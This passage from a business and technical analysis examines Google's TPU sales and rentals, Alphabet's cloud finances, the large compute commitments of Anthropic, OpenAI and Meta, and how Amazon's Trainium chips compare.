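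1. Google signs a contract and adds its value to the cloud backlog, the total of signed business that it has not yet counted as revenue.
2. Google builds up an inventory of systems, which uses cash before any revenue appears.
3. Google delivers the systems and generally begins to count the revenue.

When Google rents out TPUs instead of selling them, it keeps the machines, so their cost counts as capital spending. Google charges that cost against profit gradually, as depreciation, and customers pay the rent over several years.

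Suppose a system costs Google $120 million to build and lasts six years. Morgan Stanley assumes a gross margin of 30% on TPU sales, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026). At that margin, Google would sell the system for $171 million and make a gross profit of $51 million on delivery. If it instead rented the system out for $45 million a year and spent $10 million a year running it, it would recover the $120 million in almost three and a half years and make a total profit of $90 million over the six years.

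This example shows why a sale is attractive to a company that is spending heavily, though it doesn't prove that renting pays better, because the rent is invented. The buyer also provides the building and electricity, and bears the loss if newer chips make the system obsolete after three years.

**Supply through Broadcom.** Broadcom can provide TPU capacity directly to a customer. Verdict reports that Anthropic will get access to about 3.5 gigawatts this way from 2027. If Broadcom sells the racks, it presumably counts the full price as its own revenue and pays Google for Google's contribution. Alphabet's reported sales would then understate how many TPUs go to outside customers.

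Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs through its cloud. It will be the first of the largest cloud companies, apart from Google, to do so. The first TPUs will arrive in 2027, and Oracle will add more over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Neither company has disclosed the capacity, the prices or which TPUs Oracle will use.

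Oracle will connect the TPUs to one another with Google's own links and optical switches, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). Oracle's network, Acceleron, will connect them to the rest of the data centre. Its network cards keep customers' traffic separate and move data between the TPUs and Oracle's databases and storage. A company that already keeps its records with Oracle could therefore use TPUs without first copying them to Google.

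Oracle is adding TPUs without abandoning Nvidia. On the day of the deal, it also agreed to expand its use of Nvidia's Vera Rubin to "multi-gigawatt scale", as Nellis (2026) reports in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Vera Rubin can bring Nvidia up to $40 billion per gigawatt, so two gigawatts could be worth up to $80 billion. Oracle also plans to offer chips from the start-up Cerebras and OpenAI's Jalapeño, so TPUs will be one of several new options for customers who could previously choose only Nvidia or AMD.

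Google has also approached "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, according to a July report (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*). These companies built their businesses around Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia has invested in some of them. They could give Google data centres that it doesn't have to build, but they may hesitate to upset Nvidia.

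Google helped create one such customer, Crux AI, an infrastructure company that will offer TPU systems. Crux AI is a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, and it appears to be the project with the investment firm Blackstone that Pichai mentioned in July. Rijo reports that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. The contract is real business for Google, but it is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an independent buyer.

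Google also takes on some of the risk of other companies' data centres. Alphabet's filing lists $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for these data centres and for power equipment. If a tenant can't pay its bills, Alphabet may have to. It is unclear how much of the total relates to buildings for TPUs. Where Google uses such buildings instead of its own data centres, it saves money at the start but may have to pay later if the tenant fails.

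### What Alphabet has reported

Alphabet doesn't report TPU sales separately. It includes them in Google Cloud's revenue, along with rented computing power, AI services and office software. The figures below come from Alphabet's first two earnings calls of 2026 and, for the third quarter, from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and 网易.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
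|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $24.8 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Google Cloud operating margin | 32.9% | 35.6% | 36.2% |
| Google Cloud backlog | $462 billion | $514 billion | $561 billion |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $35.7 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Alphabet's free cash flow | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |

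Alphabet uses "TPU sale" to mean the sale of a system to someone who will run it outside Google's cloud. If a customer rents TPUs from Google or pays to use Gemini, which may run on TPUs, that is cloud revenue. When Google runs Search on TPUs, it earns advertising revenue, not chip revenue. TPU sales are therefore only a small part of what TPUs earn for Google.

System sales brought in little in the second quarter. By the third, Kurian was calling them "a meaningful contributor" to growth, although Google Cloud Platform, the main cloud service, still provided the vast majority of revenue. He said growth was very strong even without system sales.

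Hardware sales can nevertheless make Google Cloud appear to grow faster than its services do. Cloud revenue was $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so every $1 billion of TPU systems added about 6.6 percentage points to the growth rate. If Google delivered $3 billion of systems, the rest of the business grew by about 83%, almost the same rate as total cloud revenue in the second quarter. Revenue from systems is also less steady than rental revenue because it depends on when Google delivers them.

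Alphabet added signed contracts for TPU systems to its backlog in the first quarter, when the backlog nearly doubled. TPU sales probably didn't account for most of that increase, since Ashkenazi said in July that ordinary cloud contracts made up the vast majority of the backlog. Some of those cloud contracts are for rented TPUs, but Alphabet doesn't say how many.

Alphabet expects to count slightly more than 55% of the September backlog as revenue within 24 months. That is about $309 billion, or $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $123 billion, so signed contracts alone would keep revenue growing if Google installs the capacity in time.

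In July, Ashkenazi expected Alphabet to record in 2026 only a small part of the revenue from existing agreements to sell TPU systems, and the vast majority in 2027. In October, Alphabet again said it expected a clear increase in 2027.

In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, mainly because it was installing new capacity faster than planned. It kept that forecast in October and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet has to spend $63 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the low end of its 2026 forecast.

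This capital spending covers equipment that Alphabet will use itself, including the TPUs it rents out. TPUs it is building for sale count as inventory instead, so the capital spending figure leaves out part of what Google spends on TPUs. Comparing that figure with other companies' capital spending understates the size of the programme.

Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter, $9.1 billion less than its capital spending. The gap was partly due to a growing inventory of TPUs and a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine. Alphabet should recover the cash it spent on the TPUs when customers pay for their systems, since all of the inventory already has buyers.

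### Why Google sells chips it needs

Google can't use the TPUs it supplies to outside buyers for Gemini or Google Cloud, and it could use more for both. Pichai said in October that use of Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had grown 3.5 times as fast in its first week on Google's developer platform as use of Gemini 3 had, even though Google was short of computing power. Some of the outside buyers are also developing models that compete with Gemini.

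In July an analyst asked Pichai how Google balances the two demands. Pichai said that training the most advanced models comes first, followed by products such as Search and YouTube and the cloud services that run Google's own models, and then by customers who only want computing power. Google is increasingly looking to put TPUs for these customers in the customers' own data centres or in a third party's.

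This arrangement helps if Google is running out of buildings and electricity. When it announced the Oracle deal, Google said that no single cloud provider's footprint could meet demand. Alphabet spent roughly $18 billion on data centres and networking equipment in the second quarter, about 40% of its spending on technical infrastructure. A customer with its own site takes over much of that cost, and Google can use its own sites for Gemini.

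Using outside data centres doesn't help if the limit is memory or packaging. A TPU uses the same amount of HBM wherever it is installed, so a system in Oracle's data centre still takes parts that Google could have used. Google faced both kinds of shortage in 2026, so outside data centres can ease the conflict but not remove it.

Google is renting computing power from other companies while it sells TPUs. Alphabet began to expand these rentals in the third quarter and planned to use more in the fourth, although their cost reduces Google Cloud's profit margin. Pichai defended the rentals as a way to serve very large customers until Google's own capacity is ready. A six-month rental may lose money, but it can secure a contract that is profitable over several years. Most of the TPU sales are for delivery in 2027, so cancelling them would have done little for a customer who needed capacity in 2026.

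Google's main stated reason for selling TPUs is to reach customers that its cloud can't. Pichai named AI developers, financial trading firms and users of scientific computing as sources of demand. Some of them want the machines in their own buildings and would probably buy from Nvidia if Google only offered rental. Kurian says Google's TPU customers, more than 100 by that count, start in Google Cloud. Google hopes many will go on to buy whole systems.

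These sales may lower Google Cloud's margin. Ashkenazi declined to give a margin for TPUs and described them as an expansion of Google's market. If Morgan Stanley's assumption of a 30% gross margin is right, system sales are less profitable than the rest of Google Cloud, which keeps 36% of its revenue even after paying for research, marketing and administration. Google would still make more money in total, unless it could have earned more by using those TPUs in its own data centres.

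Outside orders may also help Google obtain more chips, although Google has not publicly given this as a reason for selling TPUs. Larger and longer orders give TSMC and the memory makers a reason to reserve capacity for Google, or to build more. If that happens, selling TPUs could eventually leave Google with more of them for Gemini. But new memory factories take years to build, so the systems Google delivers in 2027 will mostly have to draw on a supply that is already short.

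## Who is buying TPUs, and why Google's rivals are among them

Anthropic, which makes the Gemini competitor Claude, has ordered far more TPUs than any other outside customer whose plans are public. OpenAI and Meta also compete with Google's Gemini, and in late 2026 news organisations reported that both were arranging to get TPUs.

| Date | Buyer | Deal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Up to one million TPUs | Agreed |
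| March 2026, amended up to October | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion for Google's cloud until July 2033 | Signed |
| 6 April 2026 | Anthropic | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom, from 2027 | Signed |
| Disclosed in October 2026 | Anthropic | TPU capacity for 2028–2031, at an estimated $125–150 billion | Committed, but the final amount is open |
| Late October 2026 | OpenAI | An unknown number of TPUs | Reported plan |
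| 2 December 2026 | Meta | 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years, and a separate contract with Google Cloud | Reported negotiations |

Anthropic, Google's biggest outside customer for TPUs, had already made its first three deals when Google announced TPU 8 on 22 April 2026.

### Anthropic's orders before the launch

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs through Google's cloud. It expected well over a gigawatt of this capacity to come online in 2026.

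The agreement of 6 April 2026 was larger and included Broadcom as well as Google. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity", starting in 2027 and mostly in the United States. Broadcom put its part at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing. Anthropic later put the agreements with Google and Broadcom at five gigawatts, in a statement carried by the Singaporean state investor GIC. Google may provide the other 1.5 gigawatts itself.

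If a million TPUs draw a little over a gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts can power roughly three million. The number will be lower if newer chips use more power.

Anthropic needed a second order so soon because it was growing fast. Its run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, a run rate of $68 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

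### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic gave no prices when it announced the April deal. It had to disclose much more on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to list its shares on Nasdaq. It filed an amended version on 2 November. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum that Anthropic must spend with each of three cloud companies and calculates the yearly averages.

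| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would generally still have to pay Google the other $21.3 billion. It can end any of the three contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

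The Google minimum covers cloud services in general, but most of it presumably pays for TPUs. It was $114.5 billion in the first version of the prospectus and rose by $6.8 billion within a week. It averages $16.5 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is a large share to depend on one customer for.

Anthropic has committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125–150 billion, depending on the price, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it. Some of the deployment is also conditional. Google is only one of the providers. Because so much is undecided, Anthropic leaves this purchase out of its table of contractual commitments, Zinner reports.

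**Broadcom's financing.** Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, presumably TPU systems, and has also agreed to lend Anthropic the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the contract, which took effect a week before the April announcement. It works as follows:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee for the equipment every quarter.
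2. Anthropic can cover the fee with a note, which is a promise to pay later, instead of cash.
3. Broadcom adds interest to the debt every quarter, at 9% a year. The rate is 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.
4. The notes can add up to $42 billion.

Broadcom never gives Anthropic any cash. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. This is expensive borrowing, and Anthropic may not need much of it, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

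A separate company has bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In August, Broadcom was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion of debt to fund AI chips for Anthropic and others, as Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*.

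Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud companies. In a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic has signed some much longer leases too. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has recorded a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, which it will deliver in 2027 and 2028.

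### Why the published totals differ

Journalists and analysts have published very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend. inter.capital counted about $145 billion before the prospectus came out. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gave two totals on the day of the first filing, and Forlini gave another. The last figure comes from the final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

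| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $145 billion | inter.capital | Early deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud capacity |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments to various suppliers, plus the TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud capacity, plus leases of chips |
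| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended prospectus |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Committed spending on computing and infrastructure in the final prospectus |

The $145 billion seems to include nothing for TPUs. Amazon's deal, worth more than $100 billion, and SpaceX's, worth up to $45 billion, already add up to that total, and Google's deal had no published price.

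Kahn's totals include the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic could pay SpaceX for Nvidia capacity by 2029. Either company can end that arrangement in 2027, so Anthropic may pay far less.

The two largest totals appear to leave out the TPU capacity for 2028–2031. Adding it to the $900.9 billion would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. But some of the contracts run for 20 years, and only about $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is still slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

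### OpenAI's plan

In late October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* cited one person familiar with the matter and gave no financial terms. Bloomberg also relied on one unnamed person, who said the final terms were not yet known. OpenAI and Google declined to comment.

The French technology site LeMagIT went slightly further on 2 November. Its article *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reported that OpenAI had half-confirmed that it would put TPUs in the data centres dedicated to its AI. LeMagIT thinks OpenAI wants more computing time to resell online, and doubts that this will be profitable. Oracle, which already supplies OpenAI with computing power, announced a plan to offer TPUs in the same week as the first reports, so OpenAI could get some of its TPUs through Oracle. The evidence suggests that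 OpenAI does plan to use TPUs, but doesn't yet show that it has ordered any.

OpenAI would be using TPUs as one of several alternatives to Nvidia. The company planned to start using its own chip, Jalapeño, before the end of 2026. It may need fewer TPUs if Jalapeño works well, but if the chip is late or disappoints, OpenAI could substitute TPUs, which other developers already use on a large scale.

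### Meta's negotiations

*Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 2 December that Meta was close to a five-year TPU lease with Crux AI, the joint venture between Google's parent company and Blackstone. The lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars. Meta was also close to a separate contract for computing capacity from Google Cloud, possibly of similar value. The companies were still negotiating both deals, and the terms could change.

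A rough calculation suggests that the reported value is plausible. If each TPU uses a little over a kilowatt, 375 megawatts would power about 340,000 of them. SemiAnalysis' tests imply that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour to own and run an Ironwood chip. At that rate, 340,000 chips would cost about $18 billion over five years. Crux AI would add its own profit, and newer chips probably cost more.

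Meta would lease three quarters of the 500 megawatts of TPUs that Crux AI plans to rent out in 2027. The lease would also make Alphabet's $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI better evidence of demand for TPUs, because a large independent company would be using the chips. Crux AI seems confident of demand, since it has asked its banks to increase a loan from $22 billion to $29 billion to buy more TPUs, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026).

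Meta already has some TPUs in its own data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes this as the first sale of TPUs to outside customers, so Meta was probably in the "select group" that received Google's first systems in the second quarter of 2026. Moving software to TPUs should be easier for Meta than for most companies because its PyTorch team helped Google develop TorchTPU.

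### Apple and the trading firms

Apple used TPUs well before the current rush. In a 2024 technical paper, it described using TPUs in Google's cloud to train the models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. It trained the larger model on 8,192 TPU v4 chips and the smaller one on 2,048 TPU v5p chips. The paper doesn't give a price or contract length. Apple used far fewer chips than Anthropic's million, but it showed that a company with demanding engineers could train a commercial model on TPUs.

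Google's customers also include the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, though Jump still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips. Trading firms don't sell chatbots or AI models, so buying from Google is less risky for them than for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

### Why rivals buy from Google

AI developers are short of computing power, and Anthropic's results show how expensive a shortage can be. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its prospectus attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations. The short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts.

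Short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure that quarter. If it had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have avoided the operating loss. A long TPU contract protects the company from short-term prices, but Anthropic has to forecast its needs years in advance and pay even if it overestimates them.

When every supplier is short of computing capacity, a buyer also has less freedom to avoid competitors. Anthropic needs several gigawatts of capacity, which few companies can supply. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can, and all three sell their own AI products.

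The contracts behind these deals are exhibits to the prospectus, but Anthropic blacked out the price of each pod, so outsiders can't tell how good a deal it got. In one of SemiAnalysis' comparisons, Ironwood was 19% cheaper per token than Nvidia's B200. If Anthropic saved that much on all its work, the $16.5 billion a year it has to spend with Google would buy computing that would cost $20.4 billion on B200s, a saving of nearly $4 billion. The saving would be smaller on work that suits TPUs less well, and it could disappear against Nvidia's newer Rubin.

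A customer can negotiate a discount from Nvidia if Nvidia believes the customer could switch to another supplier. Patel reportedly said OpenAI got one before it had installed any TPUs. OpenAI might therefore gain something from the October reports even if it ends up buying few TPUs.

凤凰网's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026) argues that OpenAI doesn't want to rely entirely on Nvidia, because a single supplier could dictate prices or fail to deliver. Anthropic has gone further than other developers in spreading its orders. It has agreed to use up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, much of it on Amazon's Trainium chips, and to buy up to two gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Anthropic said in April that this variety also makes its service more resilient.

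Buying from four chip designers helps if one has a faulty design or raises its prices, but not if memory runs short across the industry.

### Buying TPUs and Nvidia chips together

OpenAI remains one of Nvidia's biggest customers, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia*. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had committed to using Nvidia's systems on a large scale until 2030. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has installed or planned about 12 gigawatts of these systems and could expand to about 16.

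Huang's figure for Vera Rubin is up to $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 12 gigawatts would be worth up to $480 billion to Nvidia, although some of the systems are older and cost less. The four gigawatts OpenAI has not yet committed to would be worth up to $160 billion. TPUs and Jalapeño are most likely to take business from Nvidia in that uncommitted part, because OpenAI can buy them without going back on its existing plans.

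Anthropic is ordering millions of TPUs, but it is also spending heavily on Nvidia's chips through agreements with SpaceX. The first agreement was for $1.25 billion a month. After several more, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than twice the average annual minimum it owes Google.

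But the SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The TPUs from the April deal also start to arrive in 2027, so Anthropic could give up Nvidia capacity as its TPUs come online. It may instead keep both if demand continues to grow. Nvidia would lose no immediate revenue if Anthropic left, because SpaceX owns the GPUs, but SpaceX might order fewer new ones.

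Meta is in a similar position, since it designed Muse Spark Open for Nvidia's GPUs and is now negotiating for TPUs. So far, the large buyers have used TPUs to expand faster than they could with Nvidia's chips alone.

### The risk of depending on a competitor

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need computing power for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". This is a reasonable worry about Google in particular, since Pichai has ranked Google's own models and products ahead of customers who only want computing power.

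Contracts limit how far Google can favour itself, because Google has to deliver what it has sold. But it may still have some choice over who gets deliveries first and who gets extra capacity when a new model becomes unexpectedly popular. A delay of a few months can matter a great deal to a developer whose competitors release new models several times a year. If Google delivered late, Anthropic would have to fill the gap with short-term capacity at the high prices that contributed to its third-quarter loss.

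The prospectus also warns that these suppliers may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and computing needs. To reserve capacity for 2028, Anthropic has to tell Google roughly how fast it expects to grow. A request for many connected pods for a certain date could reveal when it plans to train its next large model. Google could use this information when planning Gemini, and the warning suggests Anthropic doesn't believe its contracts rule that out.

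Buying TPUs also has a technical disadvantage for Google's rivals. Google's chip designers can talk freely with the Gemini team, but Anthropic would have to describe its future models to a competitor to get chips designed around them. It will probably share less than would be ideal for performance, so TPUs may always suit Gemini somewhat better than Claude.

Anthropic Direct reduces some of these risks, because Google can't give away space in a data centre that Anthropic has leased from someone else. But if Anthropic fills the building with TPUs, it still depends on Google for the chip design, the compiler and the next generation. Anthropic is fully protected only if it can move work to other companies' chips, which is why it has spent years on software that runs its models on four kinds of accelerator.

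### When suppliers are also investors

Several companies that sell computing power to Anthropic also invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, the same month as the cloud contract, and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more before the end of 2030. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to another $15 billion. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it also arranged to sell $26 billion of stock to suppliers including Google, Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

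Some of this money returns to the companies that provided it. If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on TPUs, Google Cloud reports $10 billion of revenue over time, although the money was originally Google's. Google still owns the Anthropic shares, which are a real asset. But the revenue is weaker evidence of demand for TPUs than $10 billion from a customer that Google had not financed.

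Google's money is significant but doesn't account for most of Anthropic's spending. The $30 billion, if Anthropic drew all of it, would cover about a quarter of the minimum in the cloud contract. Anthropic raised about $79 billion, before costs, by selling new shares to the public in November, and customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter. Most of the money for its TPUs can therefore come from sources other than Google for now.

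The risk is greater if Anthropic stops growing. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports. Many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic can't cut its payments to Google in the same way.

Anthropic would also find it harder to get financing from its suppliers just when it needed it most. Google can delay part of its $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding. Anthropic could still use Broadcom's notes to cover rent, but the debt would grow at 9% or more a year while revenue fell short.

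If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would be left with unused TPUs and data centres, and its shares in Anthropic would lose value. It might also have to honour its guarantees for other companies' data centres. Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that the guarantees for lease payments alone rose from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to as much as $44 billion by July 2026. Google could recover some of the loss by using the TPUs for Gemini or renting them to someone else. That would be easy in a shortage like the one in 2026, but much harder if Anthropic's troubles came from a fall in demand for AI as a whole.

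Owning part of Anthropic also gives Google a reason to supply it well. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, their opening price valued the company at about $2.01 trillion. The agreements generally limit Google's stake to 14.99%, but even 6% would have been worth about $120 billion at that price, close to the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has to spend on Google's cloud over seven years. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google recovers part of the loss as a shareholder and part as a supplier. OpenAI and Meta can't count on the same goodwill, since neither has a comparable arrangement with Google.

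## Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia compared with TPUs

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's chips as well as Google's. Amazon designs its chips at its Annapurna Labs unit and rents them out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In October 2026 Amazon said it would also sell them to companies with their own data centres, as Google had already begun to do with TPUs.

### Two lines that became one

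Amazon started with separate chips for inference and training. AWS began renting out Inferentia, its inference chip, in 2019 and announced Trainium, its training chip, a year later. Large language models made the split less useful, because training and running them both require a lot of fast memory.

Trainium gradually took over inference as well as training. When Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024, an AWS vice president described it as built "for both training and inference", according to TechPowerUp's *Amazon AWS Announces General Availability of Trainium2 Instances*. Amazon has not released a third Inferentia chip. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) calls Trainium3 a "fourth-generation AI chip", which makes sense only if Amazon counts Inferentia in the numbering.

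Despite its name, Trainium succeeded first in inference. Chen and Patel (2026) explain in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that researchers keep changing a model's design while they develop it, so they need software that supports a very wide range of operations, which Trainium's did not. A finished model changes much more slowly, so engineers have time to tune it for the chip.

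### How Trainium3 works

Trainium3, available since December 2025, has a peak speed of 2.52 petaFLOPS at FP8, which is 55% of Ironwood's. It has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 4,900 gigabytes a second, which is 66% of Ironwood's memory bandwidth. A Trainium3 takes 20.4 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes of weights, compared with 13.6 milliseconds for Ironwood.

The chip is smaller than Ironwood but well balanced for inference. It can read about 1,940 gigabytes a second from memory for each petaFLOPS of FP8 compute, compared with 1,600 for Ironwood.

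Amazon sells time on Trainium3 in systems called UltraServers, which hold up to 144 chips. Multiplying the figures for one chip gives the size of the whole system:

- 144 × 2.52 petaFLOPS = 363 petaFLOPS at FP8
- 144 × 144 gigabytes = 20.7 terabytes of HBM
- 144 × 4.9 terabytes a second = 706 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth

Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has the same 20.7 terabytes of memory with half as many chips, and can read it about twice as fast.

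Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) claims that the new system has 4.4 times the computing power and almost four times the memory bandwidth of a Trainium2 system. Bandwidth per chip rose only 1.7-fold, so more than half of the bandwidth gain came from putting more chips in each system.

Amazon's own switches connect the 144 chips, so a message doesn't have to pass through one chip after another as it does in Google's torus. Amazon says the delay is a quarter of that in the Trainium2 system. Both the layout and the size are closer to Nvidia's than to Google's. An Ironwood pod has 64 times as many chips on its fast links.

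Larger jobs have to use Amazon's data-centre network, which Converge Digest says can connect up to one million Trainium chips, or nearly 7,000 full UltraServers. As with Nvidia's racks, developers have to keep the heaviest traffic inside each UltraServer.

Trainium handles data in tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix. Nvidia's GPUs were first built around many small threads of work, and Nvidia later added units for moving and multiplying tiles. Measurements in *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) show that Amazon's approach lets Trainium3 reach its full memory speed even when it fetches data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Comparing peak bandwidths therefore understates Trainium3's performance on work with many small reads.

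Trainium3 did even better on cost. On SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, it did more work per dollar than every other accelerator in the comparison except Vera Rubin, at every speed tested. Its main weakness was the wait for the first token. Amazon's engineers helped check the experiments, and the costs again depend on SemiAnalysis' estimates. Even so, a chip with modest specifications beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost, much as Ironwood did in some tests.

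Trainium3 benefits from a low purchase price. SemiAnalysis puts it at $20,000–25,000, and a comparable Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The Nvidia figure is ambiguous because "GB200" can mean one GPU or a module containing two. If it covers a whole module, each GPU costs about $26,500 and Trainium3 is at most a quarter cheaper.

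### Trainium3SR: a second chip for decode

On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM. According to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026), Trainium3 handles prefill and the SRAM chip handles decode.

Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, a language model it released the same day. Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chips. For an agent that has to write 20,000 tokens to finish a task, that can cut the wait from 50 seconds to about nine.

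The size of the model shows why HBM would struggle to reach that speed. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. At one byte per weight, the chips have to read 55 gigabytes for every token:

- At 400 tokens a second, they need 22 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of about five Trainium3 chips.
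- At 2,200 tokens a second, they need 121 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of about 25.

The calculation allows no time for arithmetic or for messages between chips, and those delays grow as more chips share the work. (Drafting several tokens at once would lower the requirement.)

SRAM solves the speed problem but holds very little data. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) reports that a group of the new chips keeps the entire model in on-chip memory. If each chip held 500 megabytes, like Nvidia's LPU, a 4-bit copy of Ergo would need 1,100 chips, so Trainium3SR probably makes sense only where customers will pay extra for speed.

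Nvidia's Rubin and Groq racks use the same arrangement, whereas Google put extra SRAM in the TPU 8i itself. Trainium3SR is in limited preview. Amazon plans to add capacity over the next few months and adapt more models to it, including some from its partners.

### Trainium4

Amazon expects to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. It now promises ten times Trainium3's computing power, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory. Applied to Trainium3's figures, those targets give:

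| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (calculated from Amazon's targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (petaFLOPS) | 2.52 | 25.2 |
| HBM (GB) | 144 | 288 |
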